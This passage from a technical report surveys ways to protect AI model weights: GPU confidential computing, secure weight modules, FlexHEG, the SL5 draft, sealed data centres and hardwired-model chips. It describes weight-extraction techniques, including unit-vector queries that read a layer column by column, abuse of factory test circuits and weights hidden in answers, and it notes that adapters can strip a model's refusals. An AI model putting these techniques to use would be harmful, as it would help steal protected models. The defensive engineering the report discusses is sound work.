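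The public demonstration is similarly limited. The broker released the key when Siddique supplied an approved measurement and withheld it when Siddique supplied a changed one. But the broker and the workload ran in the same Python process, without a TEE, and the demonstration used invented evidence and a placeholder key and loaded no weights. Siddique calls the test run a self-test, not an independent certification. A model owner would still have to test the hardware it plans to use.

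### What the GPU encrypts, and what it leaves readable

NVIDIA introduced GPU confidential computing with its Hopper generation and extended it with Blackwell. Both generations encrypt traffic on PCIe, the link between the CPU and the GPU. The encryption also detects tampering, so someone who controls the host can't read the weights in transit or alter them unnoticed.

Many models need several GPUs, which exchange data over a faster link called NVLink. Hopper's multi-GPU mode does not encrypt this traffic, as a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* confirms. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential computing vendor, concludes that under strict security each Hopper GPU should work on its own. This would limit a model on an H100 to what fits in 80 gigabytes of memory. Blackwell has dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink, and NVIDIA supports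 it across up to eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 systems. On the B200, a driver release enabled the feature after the hardware came out, so an owner's policy has to check the driver version as well as the chip.

Published accounts contradict each other on whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the weights most of the time. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that weights on the B200 stay encrypted there, and Corvex refers to "hardware-encrypted GPU memory". But Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in TEEs, reports that the processing cores and HBM both hold plaintext.

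Gu and colleagues' direct analysis of the H100 supports Tinfoil. They state that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory at runtime. According to NVIDIA, the H100's processor and its HBM sit in a single package, and the design treats that package as the security boundary. Hardware firewalls stop the host and other GPUs from reading the protected part of the memory. The threat model excludes opening the package to probe the memory, because this is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

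Some of the confusion probably arises because "Blackwell" covers several products. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell server card, uses external memory chips and encrypts traffic to them, according to NVIDIA's release notes. That statement does not apply to the HBM in a B200. Asad and Grunseid's claim about the B200 is weak evidence because they measured performance and explicitly assumed the security guarantee.

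| | H100 (Hopper) | B200 (Blackwell) | RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU | Not encrypted | Encrypted, up to 8 GPUs | Initial release allows one GPU per virtual machine |
| GPU memory | Plaintext inside the package | Very probably plaintext inside the package | Encrypted outside the package |

The B200 entry for memory is based on Tinfoil's account and the B200's similarity to the H100, since Gu and colleagues did not test a B200. Much of the H100's design is secret, so the researchers reconstructed it from driver behaviour, patents and NVIDIA's public descriptions. They could not establish which of two processors on the GPU produces the attestation report.

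### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads with and without protection on one server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. The server used Intel's TDX for its virtual machine.

| Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| 1 GPU, Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 34–39% |
| 1 GPU, Qwen2.5-72B, patched serving software, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | Under 1% |
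| 4 GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | About 1.5% |
| 8 GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sets of runs |
| 8 GPUs, training | 10–13% |

The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed, and most of the cost comes from communication. Whenever the CPU gives the GPU a piece of work, the instruction crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds:

added time per step ≈ number of instructions × 12 microseconds

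In one test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the software sent about 185 instructions per step, where a step adds one token to each answer in progress. The formula predicts an extra 2.2 milliseconds per step, and the measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Software can avoid much of this delay by bundling many instructions into one. The large loss on Qwen3-8B had a related cause. The standard software waited for each token to return to the CPU before continuing, and a patch removed most of the delay.

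Encrypting NVLink reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 10 to 18 per cent, and patches cannot remove that overhead. Its effect on performance depends on how the operator divides the model. When GPUs had to combine their results at every layer, the performance loss grew from 9 per cent with inputs of 4,000 tokens to 14.5 per cent with inputs of 32,000. For a different model, divided so that its GPUs avoided most of that traffic, the loss instead fell from 11 per cent to 2 per cent.

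Loading the weights is also slower with protection on. The paper reports CPU-to-GPU speeds of 3.5 to about 10 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 without it. At those rates, 100 gigabytes would take 10 to 29 seconds to load instead of 2, a small delay for a model that then runs for weeks.

In NVIDIA's own tests of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on a B300 system, throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent with between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. The company advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance, which the system reached in some of these conditions but not most. Both sets of figures come from companies with an interest in the technology, and neither includes the time needed for attestation and startup. Still, in both sets, a well-configured inference service usually loses only a few per cent.

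### Any approved machine will do

A successful key release shows the owner that a machine with valid hardware signatures reported the approved software, and that the key went to that session. The guarantee applies to a class of chips, not a particular chip. If twenty of the bank's servers satisfy the policy, each can obtain the key and hold its own plaintext copy of the weights, because nothing in the encryption limits the key to one server.

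The owner can set a tighter policy by having the key server accept only one CPU identifier and one GPU key, or refuse a second release while the first machine is still running. These restrictions are useful, but whoever controls the server can change them. A key that one chip generated and never disclosed would bind the encrypted copy to that chip much more firmly.

Even when only one machine is approved, the weights are present on more than one chip. The virtual machine decrypts them on the CPU and then sends them to the GPU, or to several GPUs if the model is large. The boundary protecting the weights therefore includes at least two processors and all the software in the virtual machine.

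Whether the weights stay inside the virtual machine depends on that software. As Siddique points out, attestation does not remove an approved export function from an application. NVIDIA's design also does not claim to protect against vulnerable inference code. The virtual machine has the decryption key, the plaintext weights and a network connection, so a programming error could be enough to leak the model.

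## Could a device run a model and have no means of handing over its weights?

In the bank example, the software that ran the model could also read the weights and reach the network, so the owner had to trust all of it. Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module (SWM) that would remove that software, leaving a sealed device with no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. They argue that even the most advanced TEE systems depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one can expose the weights.

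### One prompt, from arrival to answer

Suppose a hospital has a module in its server room. Once the module passes attestation, the owner sends it encrypted weights, which the module decrypts internally and puts in a write-once store. After that nobody can alter the model, so an attacker cannot replace it with a version designed to leak. Gekker and colleagues list the module's parts and leave the circuit design to future projects, but a doctor's question about a drug would take roughly this route:

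1. The interface receives the question as a list of tokens, checks its format and length, and puts it in working memory. This memory is separate from the weight store and holds inputs, intermediate results and outputs.
2. The chip runs the model one layer at a time. Leaving out some simpler steps, the arithmetic circuits take the current intermediate values x from working memory and the layer's weights W from the store, and compute y = Wx. Each number in y is a sum over many weights. Only y goes to working memory, because the path that carries the weights ends at the arithmetic circuits.
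3. After the last layer, the chip chooses the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.
4. The interface sends out the tokens of the answer, and the chip clears its working memory.

An independent integrity monitor checks that the chip is performing only valid operations and raises a fault if it is not. Parts of the chip that share a data connection take turns on a fixed schedule, so that the timing of one part's traffic reveals nothing about another's. The hardware also checks that memory addresses are authentic and that the program follows its permitted path.

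### Why no command would return a weight

A GPU can copy data from one part of its memory to another, so a program that can reach the weights can usually send them out. An SWM would have no copy instruction, no command that takes an address in the weight store, and no wire from the store to the outside. If the design is sound, an attacker who tried every possible command would get only answers and error messages.

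A device with no instruction for copying out its weights can still leak them through matrix multiplication. Suppose an attacker could choose the input x to a weight matrix W and read the output Wx. Setting x to (1, 0, 0, …) gives the first column of W, and moving the 1 along one place at a time gives the remaining columns. The interface must therefore accept and return only tokens, so that nobody outside can set or read the intermediate values.

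Ordinary language models do something similar in their first step, when they look up a row of weights for each token in the prompt and use that row as the starting values. This puts some weights directly into working memory, so the two memories cannot be completely separate for a standard model, and the narrow interface has to protect whatever crosses it. Gekker and colleagues regard designing an interface that limits how much the answers reveal about the weights as an open research problem.

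### Proving that there is no other way out

Testing covers only the command sequences that somebody tries. In formal verification, engineers state a property mathematically and a computer checks a proof that the design satisfies it in every case. For an SWM, the property might be that once the weights are loaded, nothing leaves the module except error codes and the tokens the model generates from its prompts.

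Gekker and colleagues expect this to be more practical for an SWM than for a commodity processor with billions of transistors, because the module would do much less. As a precedent, Petrie and Aarne (2025) report in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the security logic on some of the small control processors inside NVIDIA's GPUs appears to be formally verified. In *flexHEG*, a talk on hardware security, Davidad cites HACMS, a 2010s project of the US defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs.

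The method's need for expert labour has traditionally limited its use. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt, conceived and funded by RAND's AI security centre, to speed up the work with AI. Its target is about 1,200 lines of Linux code that set up connections for the encryption protocol WireGuard. An accelerator (a chip specialised for AI arithmetic, such as a GPU) is a much larger target, but Gekker and colleagues also expect AI coding agents to make verification cheaper.

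A proof applies to the design, not to a particular chip. It would not show that a factory had added an extra circuit, or that a carefully timed voltage spike could make a correct circuit misbehave. It also would not stop someone from opening the case and probing the wires.

### Why a key is easier to seal than a model

Banks and other organisations already use sealed devices called hardware security modules (HSMs), which use cryptographic keys without releasing them. A bank's computer can send an HSM a document to sign, and the HSM returns the signature but never the key. An SWM would similarly run a model and return its outputs but never its weights.

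An HSM's secret is much easier to protect than a model's weights. It may be only 32 bytes long, and decades of cryptographic research have made the HSM's operations provably safe, so an attacker can collect signatures without learning the key. Gekker and colleagues say no comparable research exists for AI inference. They also note that HSMs contain fairly simple cryptographic chips, whereas an SWM needs what is effectively a full GPU.

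The enclosure must let out the GPU's heat, which Petrie and Aarne put at up to 1,200 watts for one NVIDIA B200. Walls that block probes also tend to trap heat, and a hole for air or coolant could let a probe through. The security layer could sit between the chip and its cooler if it were very thin and conducted heat well. Alternatively, air could pass through a metallised foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, while a radio sensor checks that the foam's shape has not changed. With liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

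Designers also have to decide how much to enclose. A sealed rack is quicker to design than a sealed chip because it has to change less for each new accelerator. But an attacker who opens a rack reaches many GPUs at once, and the rack's larger surface leaves more room for flaws. A rack is also more likely to contain a part that fails, and ideally nobody would ever open the enclosure to replace it, so Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips from the start.

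Gekker and colleagues suggest keeping performance loss below 10 per cent. They think the accelerator's design is more likely to limit speed than the security features. Current confidential computing often reduces performance by only a few per cent, but it runs on GPUs that NVIDIA already sells in large numbers. An SWM would need a new chip that could keep up with those GPUs and would probably have a much smaller market.

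### What happens when someone drills into it

A tamper-responsive enclosure often has a fine mesh of conductors in its walls. A circuit continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance. Drilling through the wall cuts or shifts a conductor, which changes the measurement and causes the device to erase its secrets. A battery keeps the sensors running if the attacker first cuts the power. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, odd voltages, and extreme or rapidly changing temperatures. Petrie and Aarne recommend many independent sensors, each able to trigger the response, so that an attacker cannot disable the whole system at a single point.

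Erasing a model takes longer than erasing a key. An H100 can access its memory at roughly 3 terabytes per second, so overwriting 80 gigabytes would take about 27 milliseconds, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. If the SWM's weight store is physically write-once, the device could not overwrite it at all. The obvious solution is to keep the stored weights encrypted and erase only their key. Plaintext weights would then exist only in the circuits using them at that moment, but the chip would have to decrypt weights continuously while running the model.

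Some enclosures can detect tampering without a battery. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes devices that derive their encryption key by measuring manufacturing variations in the enclosure wall. Damage to the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer derive the key or decrypt its contents. Generating the key can take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne would pair this method with active sensors. The key also passes through wires and registers when the device uses it, where an attacker might read it.

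A device could also permanently disable its chip by sending a surge of voltage through it, permanently changing thousands of tiny built-in switches, or igniting a reactive material on its surface. An owner worried only about theft does not need this, because erasing the secrets is enough. Disabling the chip matters more when the aim is to control its future use. If a false alarm erases the secrets, the hospital loses its service until someone reloads the model. If it disables the chip, the hospital loses the hardware.

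### What the certificates cover

The US government standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, covers interfaces, authentication, self-tests and physical protection, among other things. It has four levels. At Level 2, tampering must leave visible evidence. At Level 3, the module must also erase its secrets when someone opens a cover. At Level 4, it must detect penetration from any direction and cope with abnormal voltages and temperatures.

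As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at Level 4 of the FIPS 140 standards, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM device had been broken. The manufacturers disclose little about how the protection works, so it is hard for outsiders to judge.

These certificates provide little evidence of security against OC5, RAND's class for the most capable states. Gekker and colleagues point out that the standard's designers did not explicitly have such attackers in mind. An SWM would need a stricter specification, including defences against attackers who infer secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find the cost per device hard to estimate.

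That cost would matter a great deal to a government trying to cheat on a limit for AI computing, which might have to tamper with thousands of chips without anyone noticing. But a thief needs to open only one module to get the weights, and can then copy them freely. An OC5 attacker could devote a whole operation to opening that module, and could practise on others of the same type.

Gekker and colleagues report that leading firms estimate it would take 18 months to four years to develop resistance to tampering by states. That would be between early 2028 and mid-2030, counting from the paper's publication in July 2026. The estimate covers only the tamper resistance. Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module, with its accelerator, enclosure and interface, to be several years from production.

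### A sealed chip that can still run anything

An SWM would be no use to a customer who wanted to train a new model or try out new software. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) keeps a general-purpose AI chip and adds a second processor to supervise it. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned Petrie, Aarne and colleagues to develop the overall concept, which they describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

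The AI chip and its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor". In the strongest version, this processor controls an interlock, a component that all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through. The processor can require that weights leave the enclosure only when encrypted for devices it has approved. To set up a group of chips, each guarantee processor generates a session key, encrypts it with the approved recipients' public keys and sends it to them. The weights can then travel between enclosures without appearing in plaintext on the cable.

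Petrie and Aarne estimated how much of an H100's computing power this encryption would use, assuming about 75 operations per byte:

share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Traffic to encrypt | Bytes per second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the host computer (PCIe) | 128 billion | About 0.5% |
| Links between GPUs (NVLink) | 900 billion | About 3% |
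| The GPU's own memory | 3,000 billion | About 11% |

The figure for memory is also relevant to an SWM that keeps its weights encrypted so that it can erase them quickly. Decrypting the weights on the arithmetic circuits could by itself use up the whole 10 per cent performance allowance. Dedicated encryption circuits would avoid much of that slowdown but would take up space and use power.

FlexHEG confines weights less strictly than an SWM. The weights can leave the device as ciphertext, so their safety depends on every device that can decrypt them. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that in their scheme, which uses one session key per sender, a compromised recipient could read everything its senders transmit to the group.

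General-purpose computing is harder to secure because the operator can write a program that hides weights in what looks like an ordinary answer. Encryption does not help if the operator is meant to read the answer, so the guarantee processor needs a way to identify safe programs. It could keep logs for human auditors, look for suspicious patterns, or make the operator declare each computation and then recompute random parts to check. It could also restrict the operator to a limited set of commands, much like an SWM's interface, but firmware would enforce the limit instead of fixed circuits, so a firmware bug could remove it.

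In return, FlexHEG's owners could change its rules as models and threats change, and governments could use the same hardware to verify treaties. The designers want the guarantee processor to be open source so rival parties can check it for back doors.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG features would displace older ones in the most advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. A modified network card could be ready sooner, but it can monitor only the traffic that passes through it, so the enclosure would have to block every other route out of the machine. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they say early versions may have to compromise on security.

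### What the SL5 draft asks of an AI chip

Thiergart and colleagues take a less radical approach in their draft SL5 standard. They keep the accelerator, the host computer and much of the usual software, and specify what the accelerator must do even if an attacker controls the host. The accelerator needs its own root of trust and a key store that the host cannot read. Accelerators must authenticate one another before exchanging data, without relying on the host. Each must also block the host from accessing its memory while that memory holds decrypted data.

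| Requirement | Current position |
|---|---|
| The accelerator controls who can read its memory | On NVIDIA's Blackwell, this depends on a TEE in the CPU |
| The accelerator runs only signed code | On Blackwell, checking the code also depends on the CPU |
| Chips encrypt all traffic between them | Blackwell supports this for up to eight GPUs, and NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 for 72 |
| Tamper protection covers the computing cores and memory | Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks |
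| Permitted operations cannot leak weights in combination | Current systems have no mechanism for this |

The figure for Vera Rubin comes from VentureBeat, which reports that the system encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA announced the system in January 2026, so ordinary commercial development is closing at least one of the gaps in the table.

Accelerators must be able to multiply matrices and move results, and an attacker could combine these permitted operations to extract the weights. A compromised host could multiply the weights by (1, 0, 0, …) and export the result as if it were an answer, even though each operation carried a valid signature. The draft suggests two possible remedies. Firmware could check that operations run only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, engineers could merge many small operations into larger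 programs and verify that none of them can leak weights, alone or in combination. The second method needs no help from the chip maker but may be complicated to implement. Either remedy would make an ordinary accelerator more like an SWM, which runs a fixed program.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip makers need years to develop such features, so AI companies must get involved while the makers are still planning a chip's architecture. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

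### Drawing the boundary around a building

Sealing a whole building avoids many of these difficulties. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that would run trained models at SL5. The design divides each facility into strictly separated parts that communicate through formally verified protocols, and it relies on one-way data links called data diodes.

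A data diode might be an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so data can travel only one way. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it does so with software, and an attacker who finds a bug can change its rules. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) explains that if no information can leave a system, its secrets stay confidential even after an attacker has taken it over.

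A data centre that answers questions cannot meet that condition. It could use one diode for incoming prompts and another for outgoing answers, which would stop an outsider from sending commands in through the outgoing link. But malicious software inside could still hide pieces of the weights in the answers, so the facility also needs a cap on its output, like the one RAND suggested in 2024.

The SL5 draft includes such a cap for its "weight enclaves", isolated areas for the machines that can access the most sensitive models. Hardware enforces the cap, so it holds even if nobody notices the theft. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. Any transfer too large for the cap must go on encrypted physical media, so training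 one model across several sites could be impractical.

The operating conditions are strict. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) designed an AI data centre that could resist a state. It has fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and very few staff on site, and they accepted that its service would be intermittent and slow. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose design has limited potential. RAND recommends its own facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that the restrictions make them unsuitable for most other uses.

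A building has room for ordinary cooling and spare parts, and its owner does not have to wait for a new kind of chip. However, plaintext weights may exist on many machines inside, so security also depends on the people who enter. The hospital could send questions to such a facility but could not have one in its server room. The design is therefore useful for an AI company protecting its own models, but much less useful for an owner that wants to send weights to a customer.

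### Which of these exist

No complete SWM, FlexHEG device or RAND-style data centre appears to exist yet, although some of the components do.

| Design | Status |
|---|---|
| HSM for cryptographic keys | On sale |
| Sealed general-purpose server | On sale |
| Tamper-detecting enclosure for AI chips | In development |
| Secure weight module | Proposal |
| FlexHEG | Design, with a prototype of an add-on that measures power use |
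| Accelerator that meets the SL5 draft | None available, though some chips meet parts of it |
| RAND's secure inference data centre | Design that uses existing technology |

The sealed server is the ENFORCER SRX1 from Private Machines. HashiCorp's partner listing, *Private Machines*, describes it as the first cloud-ready server certified to Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. The server shows that a tamper-responsive enclosure can hold a whole computer, but an enclosure for an AI accelerator must remove far more heat. The start-up TamperSec is working on enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment notice by jonathan h seeking engineers to design and prototype them.

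RAND's proposed data centre is probably the closest to construction. RAND says builders could start today with proven technologies, and recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. The task force behind the SL5 draft plans to prototype new security measures. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the industry, on its current path, will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

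## What changes when the weights are manufactured into the silicon?

A hardwired model already exists as a working chip, unlike the secure weight module. The Toronto company Taalas unveiled one in February 2026, and the chip maker AMD bought the company that November. Taalas designed its chip to be fast and cheap to run, so any security benefit is a by-product. The model's owner never has to send weights to the chip once it is in use, which removes most of the points at which an operator could intercept them. But the chip cannot erase its weights, and the companies that make it need a full copy of them.

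### Turning weights into wiring

Running a language model mostly means multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results. A GPU has to run any model, so its multipliers must work for any pair of numbers. If the weights will never change, a designer can instead build a circuit that multiplies by one particular number. Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, gives the example of multiplying by 7:

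7x = 8x − x

In binary, multiplying by 8 shifts the digits three places, which wires can do without any logic. The multiplier then needs only a single subtraction.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, take the idea further. Their model uses 4 bits per weight, so a weight can have only 16 possible values. The circuit has one region for each value, and each input's wire runs to the region that matches its weight. The region adds up its inputs and multiplies the total once. With weights of 3, 5, 3 and 5 and inputs of 2, 1, 4 and 6, the calculation is:

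3 × (2 + 4) + 5 × (1 + 6) = 53

Each of these circuits takes 2,880 inputs and needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. To learn a weight's value, someone would have to find out where its wire ends.

Taalas puts mask ROM, read-only memory whose contents the factory sets with metal wiring, beside the arithmetic circuits. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one Taalas model to the next.

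Some of the chip still has to be rewritable. As a model works through a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token so far, and this context grows with each new one. According to Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, the company's chip has fast rewritable memory for this context and for fine-tuned weights. The fine-tuned weights take the form of a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra numbers that adjusts the output of a fixed weight matrix W:

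y = Wx + B(Ax)

A and B are long, thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. A typical adapter for it, with an inner dimension of 16, has about 131,000 weights, less than 1 per cent as many. The owner can replace A and B at any time, but W is fixed when the chip is made.

### What Taalas has built

The chip, called HC1, can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that anyone can download from Meta.

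| | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 17,000 tokens per second for one user | Measured by Taalas |
| Size and process | 815 square millimetres, TSMC's 6-nanometre process | Existing chip |
| Power | About 200 watts per card, 2.5 kilowatts for a server with several cards | Reported for existing hardware |
| Weights | A mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers | Existing chip |
| Time from a new model to a chip | Two months | Company claim |
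| Speed on DeepSeek R1 (671 billion weights) | About 12,000 tokens per second for one user | Simulation of many chips |
| Second-generation chip, HC2 | Models of about 20 billion weights | Planned |

The chip's area comes from merginit's *Taalas and the Path to Ubiquitous AI*, and the server's power and the DeepSeek simulation from Kaitchup. The speed comes from Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the launch post by Taalas's co-founder and chief executive, and a little arithmetic shows why it is hard to match. A model like this uses nearly all its weights for every token. A chip that fetched them from memory, at only 3 bits each, would have to read:

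17,000 × 8 billion × 3 bits ≈ 51 terabytes per second

That is about 17 times what an H100 achieves. GPUs partly compensate by serving many users each time they read the weights, but this does not speed up any single user's answer.

Bajic says HC1 is nearly ten times as fast as the best alternative, costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. He acknowledges that its low-bit weights make its answers somewhat worse than the same model's on a GPU, so the comparison is not quite like for like. heise's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes HC1 as a technology demonstrator, although Taalas has offered public access to it through a chatbot and a programming interface.

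The two-month figure is harder to assess. Taalas had existed for two and a half years when it released HC1, and a second model on the same platform would be a better test of how quickly new chips can follow. Bajic expected to have one in the laboratory by spring 2026, but AMD's announcement of the purchase that August does not mention it.

AMD (2026) announced the agreement to buy Taalas on 6 August and said it would combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs. It completed the purchase on 17 November, according to 박's *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (2026), a Korean news report. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions the report does not specify. After the deal closed, the Russian report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) noted that AMD had not said which accelerators would use the technology or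 when they would go on sale.

That leaves the timing of HC2 unclear. In February, Bajic planned to deploy it in the winter with a "frontier" model and standard 4-bit weights. At 20 billion weights each, a model the size of DeepSeek R1 would need about 34 chips.

### Two designs without a finished chip

Liu and colleagues' Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Unit (HNLPU) and Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture (ITA) both manufacture the model's weights into the silicon. HNLPU is for data centres, while ITA is a cheap plug-in device for a laptop.

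| | HNLPU | ITA |
|---|---|---|
| Model | gpt-oss 120B (120 billion weights) | TinyLlama (1.1 billion) or Llama 2 (7 billion) |
| Silicon | 16 chips, 13,232 square millimetres in total, 5-nanometre process | One chip of 520 square millimetres or eight totalling 3,680, 28-nanometre process |
| Estimated cost | $184 million for the first system, $44.3 million for each new set of weights | $314 or $415 per device if a factory makes 10,000 |
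| Estimated speed | 249,960 tokens per second across up to 216 conversations | 10–20 tokens per second with a laptop's processor |
| Evidence | Simulation based on a detailed circuit layout | Calculations and a small test on reprogrammable hardware |

HNLPU's cost depends mainly on photomasks, the stencils used to print each layer of a chip. A simple version of the design would need more than 200 mask sets at about $30 million each, or over $6 billion. Liu and colleagues' wiring method fits the model on 16 chips that differ only in a few upper layers. The chips can share the masks for all the other layers, including the most expensive ones, which cuts the total mask cost to about $65 million.

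HC1 offers a rough check on this estimate. It fits about 9.8 million weights per square millimetre, and HNLPU would fit about 9.1 million using a slightly newer process. The two designs store weights differently, but a real chip has at least reached the density assumed in the simulation. The costs are also broadly consistent. Liu and colleagues estimate $38 million to hardwire an 8-billion-weight Llama model, and Bajic says Taalas spent $30 million on its first product. HNLPU's claimed speed advantage of 5,555 times over an H100 is less convincing, because it is based on a GPU speed of only 45 tokens per second, which looks low for a chip that can serve many conversations at once.

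The evidence for ITA is much weaker. Li's formula gives an area of 850 square millimetres for the smaller model, but Li then uses 520, which is less than the 528 allowed for the weights alone. The unit costs of $52 and $165 leave out the cost of setting up production. In the hardware test, a single artificial neuron needed 45 per cent less logic when hardwired, but a small complete network needed 15 times as much logic as the conventional version and did not fit on the test device. Li takes this as a sign that the design needs custom chips. The hardwired network probably needed more logic because it has a separate circuit for every weight, while the conventional one could reuse its multipliers.

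### What an operator can no longer steal

With a hardwired model, the bank from the earlier example receives a card with the model already inside. There is no encrypted file that someone could keep and decrypt if the key leaks later, no key server to misconfigure, and no plaintext copy in the CPU's memory. Malicious software on the bank's computer can query the chip, but it has no weights file to copy.

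Whether the software can get the weights some other way depends on what the chip accepts and returns. ITA has a serious weakness here because its chip only multiplies by the fixed weights. The host computer relates each token to the earlier ones and chooses the next, so it sends the chip lists of intermediate values and receives the results of the multiplication. A secure weight module has to prevent this. An operator could use the (1, 0, 0, …) trick on the first layer to read its weights column by column (up to a scaling factor).

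For the 7-billion-weight model, this would take 4,096 inputs, or about seven minutes at ten per second. The attack would reveal less than 1 per cent of the weights, and later layers would be harder to extract because the operator cannot set their inputs directly. But it needs only software, and Li's security analysis does not cover it.

HNLPU does more of the computation on its own chips, but it keeps the token embedding table in high-bandwidth memory. The owner would still have to load and protect that part of the model. The chips also pass intermediate values to one another over links that a secure version would have to encrypt.

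HC1 has an advantage because it holds the whole model and its context, so it could accept and return only tokens. However, Bajic's post does not explain which commands the host can send or what happens to the chip's factory test circuits. Manufacturers commonly build in circuits that can read a chip's internal values so they can find faulty chips. Unless the maker permanently disables these circuits before delivery, someone could use them to read out the weights, even if the normal interface has no command for that.

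### The copies made along the way

To have a model hardwired, its owner must give the weights to a chip designer, who converts them into a layout file. A mask maker turns the file into photomasks, and the foundry (the factory that makes the chips) uses them to print the pattern on silicon. The owner can encrypt the file in transit, but the mask maker's equipment needs the unencrypted pattern. Someone who copied the layout file and knew how it encoded the weights would have the whole model without touching a chip. For a Taalas chip, they would need the patterns for only two of the chip's layers.

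An AI company that keeps its weights on a few guarded machines would therefore need several other companies to protect them just as well. It could ask those companies to delete the files afterwards, but they would have to keep the masks for as long as it wants more chips. Faulty chips contain most or all of the model, so someone has to account for them too.

HNLPU's layered design suggests a way to involve fewer people. Its lower layers are the same in every chip and contain no weights, so a factory could make them in advance. A trusted facility could then add the upper layers, which do not require the most advanced printing equipment. Liu and colleagues propose making wafers in advance to save money and do not discuss secrecy. Nobody appears to have tried dividing the work this way for a hardwired model.

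Every finished HC1 contains a full copy of its model. Li's cost estimates cover 10,000 to a million devices, so customers would hold that many copies. Liu and colleagues assume that one system would be fast enough to meet demand for a widely used service. That system would come closer to holding the only copy, since nobody can duplicate a chip with a software command. But its owner would also have to destroy the masks, layout files, faulty chips and original weights, and the system could not prove that the owner had destroyed any of them.

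The copies on the chips are also permanent. A hardwired chip computes directly with the pattern of its wires, so it has no key to erase, unlike a sealed module with encrypted weights. The model remains in the chip when the power is off. A voltage surge could stop the chip from working, but would probably leave much of the pattern intact.

Li describes a hybrid chip that hardwires 60 to 70 per cent of the weights and keeps the rest in rewritable memory so the owner can update them. This would also restore some control, because the owner could withhold the rewritable weights until the chip passed attestation, and the chip could erase them if someone tampered with it. A thief would still have well over half the model, far more than the quarter that already worried RAND.

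### A fixed model still needs attestation

A user who sends a prompt to the bank's server cannot see which chip is inside. The operator could replace the hardwired chip with a GPU running a cheaper model, or with a program that records every prompt. The chip therefore needs its own secret key and a certificate from its maker, as a GPU does. Bajic's post does not mention either for HC1.

The chip does not have to measure its fixed weights each time it starts, but something has to connect its signature to a particular model. Taalas's chips share nearly all their layers, so if the signing circuit is in the shared layers, it will be identical in chips that contain different models. The factory could record the model in each chip's certificate, but users would then have to rely on its records being accurate. A designer could also write an identifier into the same layers as the weights, so that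 one could not change without the other.

The adapter is the other thing a user needs to know about. Although it is tiny compared with the model, it can change the model's behaviour considerably. An adapter is a common way to apply the kind of further training that removes a model's refusals. A report that identified only the hardwired model could be completely accurate while the chip gave answers that its owner had trained it never to give. The signed report would need to contain at least:

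R = Sign( V ‖ H(adapter) ‖ M ‖ N ‖ K )

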